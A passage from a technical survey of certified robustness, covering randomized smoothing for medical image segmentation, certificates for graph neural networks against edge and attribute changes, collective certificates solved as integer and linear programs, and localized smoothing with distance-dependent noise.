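| Lungs (JSRT) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Heart (JSRT) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Clavicles (JSRT) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Skin lesions | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

At radius 0.34, the denoising method scored 0.94 for lungs and 0.91 for the heart. It scored 0.63 for clavicles and 0.83 for skin lesions, compared with 0.58 and 0.41 for SegCertify. On colonoscopy images at the same noise level, the denoiser raised the score from 0.15 to 0.45, which is still far too low for practical use.

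SegCertify's collapse at radius 0.67 was again measured on a network trained at a quarter of the noise used for certification. The study has no network trained at σ = 1.0, so it can't separate the benefit of denoising from the harm from that mismatch. The radii follow the same convention as in the DenoiseCertify experiments, so the same doubt about their scale applies.

Heavy noise degrades the segmentation of thin structures much more than that of large organs. A lung remains visible as a large dark area in a blurred image, but a clavicle is a narrow strip, and the areas of abstention around it grew with the noise. Laousy and colleagues also note that denoising blurs fine boundaries, such as the edge of a skin lesion. At radius 0.67 the procedure abstained on 12% of the pixels of a JSRT image, presumably more than the area of both clavicles, so the way abstained pixels are counted affects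 the clavicle score more than any other.

The results also depend on the segmentation network. On the Shenzhen X-rays at radius 0.67, the certified Dice score with the denoiser was 0.90 for ResUNet++ and 0.89 for U-Net, a standard medical network, but 0.04 for DeepLabV2. This contradicts Laousy and colleagues' description of the method as maintaining good results on all three networks.

### A denoiser trained on ordinary photographs

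The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet photographs but also worked on X-rays. For comparison, Laousy and colleagues trained three U-Net denoisers on JSRT X-rays, one for each noise level. The diffusion model gave better certified scores than all three and preserved more detail.

This is evidence that a hospital may not need a medical denoiser to use the method. It is weaker evidence on whether medical training data would help, because the denoisers differ in more than their training data. The U-Nets were trained on about 170 X-rays, while the diffusion model is a very large network trained on a huge collection of photographs. A diffusion model trained on large numbers of X-rays might do better than either.

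Skin and colonoscopy images are colour photographs, like those in ImageNet, so the X-rays were the only images in the study that differ fundamentally from ImageNet. The study did not include CT, MRI or ultrasound images, which have different textures and kinds of noise.

### What the guarantee covers in a clinic

In a clinic, someone could introduce a perturbation within the certified radius by altering a file before it reaches the segmentation software. A radius of 0.67, spread evenly over a greyscale image of 512 by 512 pixels, lets each pixel change by about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255.

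Most causes of error in a hospital involve larger changes. Brightening every pixel of that image by a single step is a perturbation of norm 2.0, three times the largest radius in the study. A different scanner, another exposure setting, a patient who moves or a metal implant changes the image far more. The study's certificates don't rule out errors from any of these causes, even though the images may look normal to a doctor.

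The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the reference masks. The certificate doesn't use these masks, but the certified Dice score does. If the expert drew the edge of a lesion in the wrong place, a high score means that the model stably reproduces that mistake.

Attack studies give a sense of how large harmful perturbations can be. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, attacked a U-Net that outlines thyroid nodules (lumps in the gland). The attacker could submit 500 altered versions of each image and see the resulting masks, but had no access to the network's internals. The images had 256 by 256 pixels with values from 0 to 1. The table gives average results for 31 test images. Without an attack, the network's average Dice score on these images was 0.76.

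| Attack | Mean ℓ2 norm | Dice score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise concentrated at the nodule's edge | 5.9 | 0.47 |
| Changes to mid-frequency texture | 5.0 | 0.65 |
| General-purpose attack on single pixels | 0.29 | 0.75 |

The two attacks designed for ultrasound have norms more than seven times the largest radius in the medical certification study. With τ = 0.75, certifying a radius of 5.9 would need σ ≈ 8.7, a noise level almost nine times the range from black to white. No denoiser could recover an image from that. A radius of 0.34 would cover the general-purpose attack, but that attack did almost no harm. An attacker who knew the network's weights might do more harm within the same norm, and only a certificate could rule this out.

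The comparison is loose because the two studies used different organs, image types and networks. The attack also used the reference mask to guide its search, and a real attacker would usually not have that mask. Dietrich and McShannon measured visual similarity with a formula and did not ask radiologists whether they could see the changes.

A simple defence, blurring and filtering the image before segmentation, raised the Dice score under the speckle attack from 0.47 to 0.57 with almost no loss on clean images. It runs the network once, while the certified method runs the denoiser and the segmentation network at least 110 times each. But the simple defence has no guarantee, and the attacks were not designed to get around it.

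### Medical certificates since 2023

Little work has followed the 2023 study. *CalCErt* (2026), which certifies how well a medical classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy, reviews earlier certified methods in medical imaging and cites only one for segmentation, which uses smoothing and diffusion models. Two other kinds of certificate have been tested on medical images along with other data. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* certifies networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as the input changes, and its tests include colonoscopy images of polyps. Hashemi and colleagues tested their conformal method, which derives guarantees from a calibration sample, on lung images and retinal scans.

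Nobody seems to have published a smoothing-based certificate for three-dimensional scans such as CT volumes. Laousy and colleagues left this extension to future work. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) addresses 3D segmentation, but with conformal prediction, whose guarantees concern errors on new scans that resemble the calibration scans, not an attacker's changes to one scan.

For 3D scans, denoising is a bigger obstacle than the number of voxels, the 3D equivalents of pixels. A volume of 100 slices with 512 by 512 voxels each has 26 million outputs, but at τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001 the minimum number of noisy copies rises only to 84, from 75 for a Cityscapes image. The diffusion model in the 2023 studies handles one flat image at a time, so each noisy copy of the volume would need 100 runs. The model would also fill in missing detail in each slice without using the neighbouring slices,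 so a thin vessel that runs through several slices could appear in one denoised slice and vanish from the next.

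## Smoothing a graph to certify one node

Gaussian noise suits images because a colour with noise added is still a colour. In a graph, it would turn zeros and ones into fractions and put a weighted edge between every pair of nodes. It is also a poor match for the attack, because flipping one bit is a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1. At a top-class probability of 0.95, certifying a single flip requires a σ of about 0.61, and at that σ about a fifth of the absent edges would end up closer to 1 than to 0.

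Flipping every bit with the same small probability works poorly because real graphs are sparse. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. Flipping 1% of the possible edges removes about 80 real ones and adds about 39,000 false ones, so the average paper has 28 false neighbours and six real ones. This noise is still too weak to be useful, because it certifies a node against a single flip only if the top-class probability exceeds 0.995.

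### Separate noise for ones and zeros

Bojchevski and colleagues use two probabilities instead of one. The noise deletes each existing entry with probability p₋ and adds each missing entry with probability p₊. In one of their experiments, the edge probabilities were p₋ = 0.4 and p₊ = 0.00002. On Cora-ML, that removes about 3,200 edges and adds about 80.

The attacker may add up to r_a entries and delete up to r_d, anywhere in the graph. As in Cohen and colleagues' proof, the certificate looks for the hypothetical base classifier that does worst on the attacked graph while matching the real one's top-class probability p on the clean graph:

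1. The clean graph x and the attacked graph x̃ differ in r_a + r_d positions. The noise acts identically on both everywhere else, so only these positions matter.
2. The procedure groups noisy copies by q, the number of these positions at which a copy differs from x. There are r_a + r_d + 1 such groups, called regions.
3. All copies in a region have the same likelihood ratio, which is the probability of drawing the copy from x divided by the probability of drawing it from x̃:

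   η_q = [p₊/(1 − p₋)]^(q − r_d) · [p₋/(1 − p₊)]^(q − r_a).

4. The worst-case classifier returns the top class in the region with the highest ratio, then in the next, and so on until these regions add up to probability p under x. It usually fills the last region only in part.
5. The procedure adds up the probability of the filled regions under x̃. If the sum exceeds one half, no attack of this size can change the label.

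The number of regions depends on the attack, not on the size of the graph. In an earlier exact method for discrete data, the number could grow with the square of the input size. On ImageNet, the earlier method took four days to compute a certificate from the votes, while the new one took 2.5 milliseconds and gave the same certified accuracy.

### A worked case: noise that only deletes

The calculation becomes very short if the noise never adds anything. Let p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.9 and p = 0.95.

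Suppose first that the attacker adds r edges. Noisy copies of the clean graph never contain these edges. Copies of the attacked graph lack them only if the noise happens to delete all r, which has probability 0.9^r. In that case the copy looks exactly like a copy of the clean graph, and the base classifier returns the top class with probability 0.95. For every other copy the proof has to assume a different label. The node is therefore certified while

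0.9^r × 0.95 > 1/2.

For r = 6 the left side is 0.505, and for r = 7 it is 0.454, so the certificate covers six additions.

Now suppose that the attacker deletes r edges. No copy of the attacked graph contains them, and a copy of the clean graph lacks all of them with probability 0.9^r. The base classifier is wrong on 5% of the clean copies, and in the worst case all of these errors fall on copies that lack the r edges. The error rate on the attacked graph is then 0.05/0.9^r, which stays below one half while

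0.9^r > 0.1.

Since 0.9²¹ is 0.109 and 0.9²² is 0.098, the certificate covers 21 deletions. For a mixed attack, the worst-case probability is 0.9^(r_a) × (1 − 0.05/0.9^(r_d)), which allows four additions together with 14 deletions, for example. (The appendix by Bojchevski and colleagues prints r_a in one exponent where r_d belongs.)

The two radii differ because an added edge that survives the noise produces a copy that could never come from the clean graph. The votes on the clean graph contain no information about such copies. Even with a top-class probability of 1, the certificate would cover only six additions, since the noise deletes all of seven added edges with probability 0.9⁷, which is below one half. After a deletion, by contrast, every possible copy could also have come from the clean graph, so a high top-class probability limits how often the base classifier can be wrong on those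 copies. At p = 0.99, the certificate covers 37 deletions.

The larger radius, for deletions, is often the one a user needs. As with a perturbed image, a certificate computed on the received graph also covers the clean graph if that graph lies within the radius. If an attacker added edges, the clean graph is a few deletions away, so the deletion radius applies. However, the attack may have lowered the top-class probability on which the certificate depends.

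With 90% of the edges deleted, a paper with six citations loses all of them in 53% of the noisy copies. A top-class probability of 0.95 is therefore realistic only if the base classifier can label the paper mostly from its own words.

### What the experiments found

Bojchevski and colleagues used a standard graph network on Cora-ML to test the certificate on attributes, which are the words in each paper's abstract. The table gives the largest certified radius, averaged over nodes.

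| Noise | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for all bits, 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Edges were harder to certify than attributes, and added edges were the hardest. Most papers have few neighbours, so a handful of new edges to papers from another field can outweigh the real ones. The researchers concluded that none of the graph models they tested was really robust, especially to changes in the edges. With a million noisy copies, certifying all the test nodes of Cora-ML took just under 25 minutes.

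### Using the network's weights

Smoothing can't make use of anything known about the base classifier. The earlier certificate in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) uses the weights directly. It applies to graph convolutional networks with ReLU units. These networks average over each node's neighbours, and a ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The attacker may flip at most q binary attributes per node and Q in total, but can't change edges.

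The certificate bounds the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. If the margin stays positive against every other class under every allowed attack, the label can't change. Computing the smallest margin exactly is intractable, so Zügner and Günnemann relax the problem. They let attributes take any value between 0 and 1, and where a unit's input could be positive or negative, they let its output lie anywhere in a triangle that contains the true ReLU curve. The result is a linear program whose minimum is never above the true one, so a positive minimum proves that the margin stays positive. Relaxing the attributes doesn't loosen the bound, because the program always has an optimal solution in which they are whole numbers.

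The method needs no sampling, and its guarantee holds with certainty instead of with probability 1 − α. It can sometimes also prove that a node is vulnerable, because the calculation produces a specific attack, and the proof is complete if that attack changes the node's label in the real network. With Q = 12 and ordinary training, 17% of the nodes of Citeseer, another citation graph, were certifiably robust and about two thirds were certifiably vulnerable. Training the network to enlarge the bounded margin raised the robust share to 76%, and accuracy on unlabelled nodes went from 67% to 68%. On Cora-ML the robust share rose from 54% to 91%.

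The drawback is that each new architecture needs its own derivation. Bojchevski and colleagues compared the two certificates on Cora-ML and found smoothing slightly better against deleted attributes and worse against added ones. The comparison is rough because one certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and the other to the original network.

### Intercepting the attacker's messages

Both certificates count changed bits, which is a poor measure of an attacker who controls a whole account or document. Each paper in Cora-ML has 2,879 attributes, far more than either certificate can cover. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) instead allows the attacker to rewrite all the features of ρ nodes while leaving the edges alone. Its certificate requires knowing the graph, the number of layers, and that the model passes information only along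 edges, but not the model's weights.

Their noise deletes each edge with probability p_d and replaces all the features of a node with a fixed placeholder with probability p_a. Let Δ be the probability that at least one message from a controlled node still reaches the target. If no message arrives, the attack has no effect, so it can change the probability of any class by at most Δ. The label is certified if

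p − Δ > p_B + Δ,

where p_B is the probability of the runner-up class. For a single controlled node w other than the target,

Δ_w ≤ [1 − ∏ (1 − (1 − p_d)^|path|)] · (1 − p_a),

where the product runs over the paths from w to the target that are no longer than the number of layers, and |path| is the number of edges in each.

One setting in the experiments was p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794. A direct neighbour with one path to the target then gets a message through with probability 0.69 × 0.206, or about 0.14. For a node two steps away, the probability is 0.69² × 0.206, or about 0.10. With several controlled nodes, Δ is at most 1 − ∏(1 − Δ_w). Since Δ must stay below one half, this bound can certify the target against at most four such neighbours or six such nodes two steps away, even if every vote agrees. As with the limit on added edges above, this is because the proof counts every copy in which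 the attacker's change survives as lost.

A fixed limit also means that precise estimates of p help little. In a test on Cora-ML, the certificates stopped improving after 2,000 noisy copies, which took 17 seconds. Scholten and colleagues also found that removing about 8% of the graph's edges beforehand made the certificates much stronger while accuracy stayed at 80%. This assumes that the attacker can't influence which edges are removed.

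The three certificates differ in what they require and what they cover:

| Certificate | What it assumes about the model | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity-aware smoothing | nothing | a limited number of edges and attributes |
| Convex relaxation | a ReLU graph convolutional network with known weights | a limited number of attributes |
| Message interception | information travels only along edges, through a known number of layers | all features of a few nodes |

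### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

*AuditVotes* addresses the main weakness of sparsity-aware smoothing, which is that added edges reduce accuracy. A p₊ of 0.1 gives useful radii against added edges, but on a graph the size of Cora-ML it also gives each node about 280 false neighbours, and accuracy on clean data falls below 50%. The defence repairs each noisy graph before the base classifier labels it, removing and adding edges according to how similar the nodes' features are. As with the denoiser for images, this step becomes part of the base classifier, so the proof stays the same.

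The second component discards votes in which the base classifier has low confidence. This changes the smoothed classifier, so it needs its own proof. A proof can treat each discarded copy as a vote for an extra class that can never win, so the usual bounds still apply to the real classes.

On Citeseer, with up to 20 inserted edges, the certified accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.6%, and the running time grew by less than 1%. The gain looks larger than it is because the starting accuracy was no better than guessing among Citeseer's six classes. The accuracy on clean data was also 14.7%, which suggests that the noise made the model give nearly every node the same label. A classifier that uses only a node's own features would be a more demanding comparison, because no change to the edges can affect it.

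The experiments leave the test nodes out of the training graph. Many earlier evaluations included them, so a model could memorise the clean graph and appear robust even if it was not robust on new nodes.

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) divides the edges among T subgraphs instead of adding random noise. It does this with a hash function, which assigns each item to a group in a fixed but irregular way. The base classifier labels the node once in each subgraph, and the most frequent label wins. Changing one edge affects one subgraph and so at most one vote. If a label wins by 250 votes to 40, for example, it survives any 104 changed votes. The guarantee is certain because nothing is estimated from a sample.

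A controlled node with many edges could still affect many subgraphs. In a second version, Li and Wang split every edge into two directed ones and put all the outgoing edges of a node into the same subgraph. A controlled node can then change only one vote on any other node, however many edges it has. The same limit applies to nodes that the attacker injects.

Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% on node classification when the attacker changes 200 edges and nodes in total. To survive 200 changed votes, the method needs more than 400 subgraphs. On a graph the size of Cora-ML, each subgraph would contain about 20 of the 7,981 edges, so the base classifier would label nearly every node from that node's features alone. Much of the certified accuracy on small graphs may therefore come from giving the base classifier very little of the graph. Larger and denser graphs leave more edges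 in each subgraph, and Li and Wang also tested a network of Amazon products with 2 million nodes and 51 million edges.

The two approaches can be combined. Adding *AuditVotes* to AGNNCert on a graph of more than 2 million nodes increased the running time by less than 6%.

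## Collective certificates: one perturbed input against all predictions

The certificates in the previous section each protect one node, but someone classifying a whole graph often wants to know how many of its labels would survive an attack. Schuchardt and colleagues showed in 2021 that the count obtained by certifying every node against the full adversarial budget can be far too low, and they gave a way to compute a better one.

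### Two ways to count the survivors

Let yₙ be the label that output n receives on the clean input x, and let B be the set of inputs the attacker can reach within the budget. Write 1[·] for a quantity that equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The number of labels that survive the worst possible attack is

min over x′ in B of Σₙ 1[fₙ(x′) = yₙ].

The attacker picks a single x′, and the sum then runs over all outputs. Certifying each output separately and adding up the results gives a different expression:

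Σₙ min over x′ in B of 1[fₙ(x′) = yₙ].

Here the minimum is inside the sum, so every output faces an x′ chosen specially for it.

The sum of minima can never exceed the minimum of the sum, because for any x′ the attacker picks, each output's term is at least as large as its own minimum. Counting output by output is therefore safe, but the result may be much too low. Suppose a model has three outputs and the attacker has three possible inputs, each of which changes a different output. The sum of minima is 0, because every output has an input that changes it, but the minimum of the sum is 2, because any one input changes only one output.

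Searching every x′ is infeasible for a real network, so collective certificates use base certificates in place of the network's actual predictions. A base certificate for output n provides a set Hₙ of inputs on which the label provably stays yₙ. Replacing fₙ(x′) = yₙ with x′ ∈ Hₙ in the two expressions gives two lower bounds on the number of surviving predictions. The sum of minima becomes the naive collective certificate, which counts the outputs whose own base certificates cover the whole budget. The minimum of the sum becomes a collective certificate in the full sense.

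### Why equal-shaped balls gain nothing

Moving the minimum outside the sum doesn't always strengthen the certificate. Under Gaussian noise with the same σ on every colour value, the base certificate of pixel n is a ball around x that contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ < Rₙ. Take three pixels with radii 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and a perturbation budget of 0.3. Any perturbation of norm 0.3 leaves the first two balls and stays inside the third. Limiting the attacker to one input doesn't weaken the attack, because the same perturbation leaves all the small balls at once. Both expressions count the pixels with Rₙ above 0.3, which gives 1.

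Schuchardt and colleagues made this point for balls in any ℓp norm in their 2022 paper. The number of pixels that SegCertify certifies is therefore a naive collective certificate, and no optimisation over its radii can raise that number.

If the noise is the same everywhere and only the top-class probabilities are known, the naive count is the best possible. A real attacker may need different directions for different pixels, but we can't rule out a model in which one direction works for every pixel from the top-class probabilities alone. For example, a base classifier could measure how far the noisy image has moved along one fixed direction u and switch each pixel's label at a cut-off specific to that pixel. Every pixel then has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to u, which is the worst case in the proof by Cohen and colleagues. A single perturbation along u changes every label whose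 radius is smaller than the perturbation.

A better bound requires the outputs to differ in some way. In real models, they usually differ in which parts of the input they depend on most, since the label of a pixel or node tends to depend far more on its surroundings than on distant parts.

### Receptive fields

The 2021 certificate uses strict locality, meaning that each output depends only on its receptive field. In a two-layer graph network, a node's receptive field is everything within two steps of it. For edge deletions, the receptive field should also include the edges leading out from its outermost nodes, because many graph networks weight a message by the sender's number of neighbours.

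Suppose an attacker deletes 20 words from papers in a citation graph, but only three of those words are from papers in the receptive field of node n. Restoring the other 17 wouldn't change the label of n, so the label is safe if the base certificate of n covers three deletions, even if that certificate would fail against 20. The base certificate only has to cover the part of the attack inside the receptive field.

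Two nodes with separate receptive fields therefore compete for the attacker's budget. A change that damages one of them does nothing to the other.

The same reasoning applies to images, although Schuchardt and colleagues did not test the 2021 method on them. Suppose a network divides an image into four equal quadrants and labels each using only the pixels inside it, and every pixel has a certified radius of 0.17. Under the ℓ2 norm, the squared changes in separate quadrants add up, so changing labels in k quadrants takes a perturbation with a total norm of at least 0.17 × √k, which is 0.24 for two quadrants. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can therefore change labels in only one quadrant, and at least three quarters of the pixels keep their labels. The naive count certifies no pixels at that budget, because 0.2 exceeds every pixel's radius.

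When smoothing provides the base certificate, the noise must also preserve the receptive fields. If the noise adds edges, some noisy copies would connect a node to papers anywhere in the graph, and its smoothed label would depend on all of them. Noise that only changes attributes or deletes edges keeps the receptive fields intact.

### The program that allots the budget

Finding the worst attack now becomes a question of where to spend the budget. Consider first an attacker who can only delete attributes, up to r of them in the whole graph. For each node n, let ηₙ be the smallest number of deletions that its base certificate doesn't cover. A node certified against up to 21 deletions, for example, has ηₙ = 22. Let ψₙₘ be 1 if node m lies in the receptive field of node n, and 0 otherwise. The collective certificate is the solution of an integer program:

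minimise Σₙ tₙ

subject to

Σₘ ψₙₘ · bₘ ≥ (1 − tₙ) · ηₙ for every node n,

Σₘ bₘ ≤ r,

with each bₘ a whole number of at least 0 and each tₙ either 0 or 1.

bₘ is the number of attributes the attacker deletes at node m, and tₙ is 1 if node n keeps its certificate and 0 if it loses it. The first constraint allows tₙ to be 0 only if at least ηₙ deletions fall inside the receptive field of n. The second keeps the total number of deletions within the budget. The program finds the smallest number of base certificates that can survive an attack, and at least that many labels remain unchanged.

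The program is small because it counts the attributes the attacker deletes at each node without specifying which ones. For Cora-ML, with 2,810 papers, it has 5,620 variables and 2,811 constraints. Limiting the changes at each node to r_loc adds a constraint bₘ ≤ r_loc.

For example, suppose four nodes have disjoint receptive fields, each loses its certificate after two changes, and the attacker can make three. The naive count of certified nodes is 0, because three changes are enough to break any one node's certificate. The integer program returns 3, because the receptive fields are disjoint and breaking two certificates would take four changes.

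The certificate guarantees that three of the four labels stay the same, but not which three, because the attacker can choose which node's label to change. For any single node, the guarantee is no stronger than the base certificate's.

The sum can also run over a chosen set of nodes. Schuchardt and colleagues (2022) compute certified accuracy by summing only over the nodes that the model labels correctly on the clean input. Suppose that 80 of 100 labels are correct and that the program over all nodes guarantees that 70 labels survive. The 30 lost labels might all have been correct, so this result alone guarantees only 50 correct survivors. Solving the integer program for the 80 correct nodes guarantees at least 50 and may guarantee more, because some of the attacker's best targets may already have had wrong labels.

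### Several kinds of change at once

If an attacker can both add and delete attributes, the base certificate is described by a set of combinations of additions and deletions rather than a single number ηₙ. The program needs the boundary of this set.

This example uses the noise from the previous section's worked case, which deletes 90% of the ones and never adds any. The bits now represent words in papers instead of edges, and the node has a top-class probability of 0.95. For each number of additions, the formula from the worked case gives the smallest number of deletions at which the certificate fails.

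| Words added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 22 | 21 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 2 | 0 |

These eight pairs form the node's Pareto front. Each pair breaks the certificate, but the certificate would hold with one fewer addition or deletion. Any other combination breaks it exactly if it matches or exceeds one of the pairs in both numbers. For example, the certificate holds for six additions and one deletion but not for six additions and two deletions.

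Schuchardt and colleagues track four kinds of change: attributes added, attributes deleted, edges added and edges deleted. They compute the front of every node in advance and encode each point as a linear constraint. The program then lets tₙ drop to 0 only if the four counts of changes inside the receptive field are all at least as large as those of one of the points. The fronts can contain many points, which makes the program larger. In their 2022 paper, they list this as a drawback of the earlier method and use base certificates that need only one constraint per output.

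### Relaxing the program

Integer programs of this kind can take very long to solve because every tₙ is a separate yes-or-no decision. The LP relaxation lets tₙ take any value between 0 and 1 and lets the attacker make fractional changes, which gives a linear program that standard software solves quickly. The relaxed problem includes every real attack along with many impossible ones, so its minimum is never above the true one and the bound remains valid.

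In the four-node example, the relaxed attacker can break one node with two changes and half of another with the third, leaving 2.5 surviving labels. The true number of surviving labels is a whole number and at least 2.5, so rounding up gives 3, which is the exact answer.

Rounding doesn't always eliminate the loss. The table compares the same four nodes under different overlaps between their receptive fields. Each node again needs two changes, and the budget is three.

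| Overlap between the receptive fields | Naive count | Integer program | Relaxation | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Two pairs, each with a node in common | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One node common to all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, two changes at the first common node break one pair. The third change, placed at the other common node, breaks nothing, but the relaxation counts it as breaking half of each remaining node and so subtracts a whole label. In the last row, two changes at the common node break all four nodes, so the attacker does as much damage with one perturbed input as with a separate one for each node.

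The relaxation would also lower the bound for nodes that no attack within the budget can break. Suppose that 100 further nodes each need ten changes and all depend on one common node. A budget of three cannot break any of them, but the relaxed attacker could put all three changes at the common node, lower each tₙ to 0.7, and so remove 30 labels from the bound. Schuchardt and colleagues avoid this by first setting aside every node whose base certificate covers the whole budget. They solve the program for the other nodes, then add the set-aside nodes back in full. This also ensures that the relaxed certificate never falls below the naive count.

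A curve over many budgets requires solving a separate linear program for each budget. With smoothing, though, drawing the noisy copies tends to take longer than the optimisation. For the 2022 version of the method on Citeseer, drawing the copies took 1,034 seconds on average and solving one linear program took 10.9 seconds.

### What "tight" means here

Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the unrelaxed certificate is tight, in the sense that no larger number follows from the receptive fields and the base certificates alone. To see why, take the attacker's best allotment of the budget and imagine a classifier that keeps the label of each node exactly as long as the changes inside its receptive field stay within its base certificate. This classifier has the stated receptive fields and satisfies every base certificate, and the allotment changes as many of its labels as the program calculated.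 (The argument assumes that the attacker can actually carry out the allotment. Nobody can delete more words from a paper than it contains.)

An actual network may be much more robust than this imaginary one. The base certificates may be loose, as they are for added edges. Attacking two nodes with overlapping receptive fields may require contradictory changes, which the program can't detect because it only counts changes. It also treats deleting a word two steps away as just as harmful as deleting one from the paper itself, although deleting one from the paper usually matters more.

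If an attack finds a single perturbed graph that changes k of N labels, no correct certificate can guarantee more than N − k. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) searches for such graphs with a genetic algorithm. Each candidate is a list of edges to flip, and its score is the model's accuracy on the resulting graph. The algorithm keeps the lowest-scoring candidates, combines them and randomly alters them. On average it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack.

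The search had to divide one budget of edits among all the target nodes, the same problem that the collective certificate describes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues restricted it to edges with at least one end at a target node, because edits outside the targets' receptive fields waste budget. They also stopped aiming new edits at nodes whose labels had already changed. Scoring candidates by accuracy worked better than scoring them by cross-entropy, a common training loss, which kept using edits on nodes the model already misclassified. These results are not directly comparable with the 2021 certificates, because the attack may also add edges.

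Akhondzadeh and colleagues also attacked the certificates themselves by searching for an edited graph on which fewer nodes can be certified. An attacker who edits a graph before its user certifies it can therefore make the certified ratio small.

### Results on citation graphs

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the certificate on citation graphs, with 20 nodes per class for training and validation. They combined it with two of the base certificates from the previous section, sparsity-aware smoothing and the convex relaxation of Zügner and Günnemann.

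With smoothing on Citeseer, the average certifiable radius for deleted attributes rose from 7.18 under the naive count to 351.73 under the collective certificate. This is about 49 times larger, with no change to the model or the base certificates.

The average is easy to misread. Schuchardt and colleagues give a formula for it in their 2022 paper, where they say that they follow the 2021 one:

average certifiable radius = Σᵣ r · (ξ(r) − ξ(r + 1)),

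where ξ(r) is the certified accuracy at budget r. Each budget counts in proportion to the share of nodes that drop out just after it, so a small group of nodes that survive very large budgets can supply much of the total.

Suppose the certified accuracy is 50% up to a budget of 40 and 2% from there up to 1,000. The formula gives 0.48 × 40 + 0.02 × 1,000, or about 39. About half of that average comes from 2% of the nodes, and the other 98% add nothing above a budget of 40. An average of 351.73 therefore doesn't show that a typical node's prediction survives 351 deletions.

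Such an uneven spread is likely in a citation graph. A paper with many citations lies in the receptive fields of many others, so a few deletions there can count against dozens of base certificates at once. The program allocates its first deletions to these papers. Papers with few connections come last, because the deletions needed for each one can change only one or two labels. If each needs ten deletions and shares its receptive field with no other target, 350 deletions break at most 35 of them.

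### Where locality fails

If every output depends on the whole input, all the ψₙₘ equal 1. Each base certificate then has to cover the entire budget, and the program returns the naive count. This happens with APPNP, a graph network that spreads predictions across the whole graph, and with image models in which every pixel can influence every label. Graph networks with many layers come close to this, because their receptive fields grow with each layer until they cover most of the graph.

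Many of these models are still softly local, meaning that each output depends on the whole input but mostly on a small region of it. The 2021 certificate can't use this, because a receptive field either includes an input element or excludes it.

Added edges cause a different failure, even in a two-layer network. The program fixes each node's receptive field before the attacker acts, so the field must include every node that a permitted attack could bring into it. If the attacker can add an edge between any two nodes, the field must include the whole graph. A budget of one added edge is then enough to reduce the collective certificate to the naive one, even though a single edge connects only one pair of nodes.

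Deleting edges can only shrink receptive fields, and adding attributes doesn't change them. Attackers who create new nodes also add edges, which can enlarge receptive fields, so *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) includes the attacker's choice of edges in the optimisation. The resulting problem is quadratic and computationally intractable in general, so the method relaxes it to a linear program.

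The 2021 method accepts any base certificate that depends only on the number of changes. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) certifies single nodes by bounding the effect of changed attributes through the network's weights. It notes that the 2021 method can convert its results into a collective certificate.

Replacing a sum of minima with a minimum of a sum also works without receptive fields, as long as something else forces the attacker to split the budget among the outputs. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training examples and must use the same tampered training set against every test input. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) applies the collective approach to models that learn a new task from a few examples, by finding the division of the poisoned examples that causes the most misclassified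 test inputs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) likewise considers a single poisoning budget across many test points, for an ensemble whose members each train on a separate part of the data.

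## Localized smoothing: different noise for different outputs

In a softly local model, each output depends on the whole input but mostly on a small region of it. The 2021 certificate gives only the naive count for such a model. An attacker who wants to change labels all over an image still has to split the budget across regions, but a certificate can use this only if it measures how much each output depends on each part of the input.

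Schuchardt and colleagues expect soft locality to be common. Convolutional networks can rely mainly on a small region around each pixel, even when their layers cover a much larger one. Many graph models are built on the assumption that linked nodes tend to share a class, so they rely mostly on a node's neighbours. Transformers may concentrate on a few parts of the input, which need not be nearby.

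Localized smoothing, a method from 2022, uses different noise for different outputs. For each output, the noise is weak on the part of the input that matters most and strong elsewhere. If a label stays the same under strong noise in a distant region, it cannot depend much on that region, so its certificate can cover large changes there.

### Noise that grows with distance

For an image, the procedure has five steps:

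1. It divides the image into a grid of cells.
2. For each cell it defines a separate noise distribution, with weak noise on the cell itself and stronger noise on cells farther away.
3. It draws noisy copies of the whole image from that distribution, runs the base classifier on them, and keeps only the labels inside the cell.
4. It takes the majority label for each pixel and computes a base certificate from the votes.
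5. It joins the cells into one mask and combines the base certificates into a collective certificate.

For an output in one cell, the noise on another cell has the standard deviation

σ = σ_min + (σ_max − σ_min) · k / W,

where W is the number of columns in the grid and k is the distance between the cells, which is the larger of their row and column differences. One setting in the experiments was a grid of 3 rows and 5 columns with σ_min = 0.15 and σ_max = 1.0. The table shows the noise it produces. The last column gives the radius for a label with a top-class probability of 0.95 if the attacker changes only pixels at that distance.

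| Distance in cells | Noise σ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
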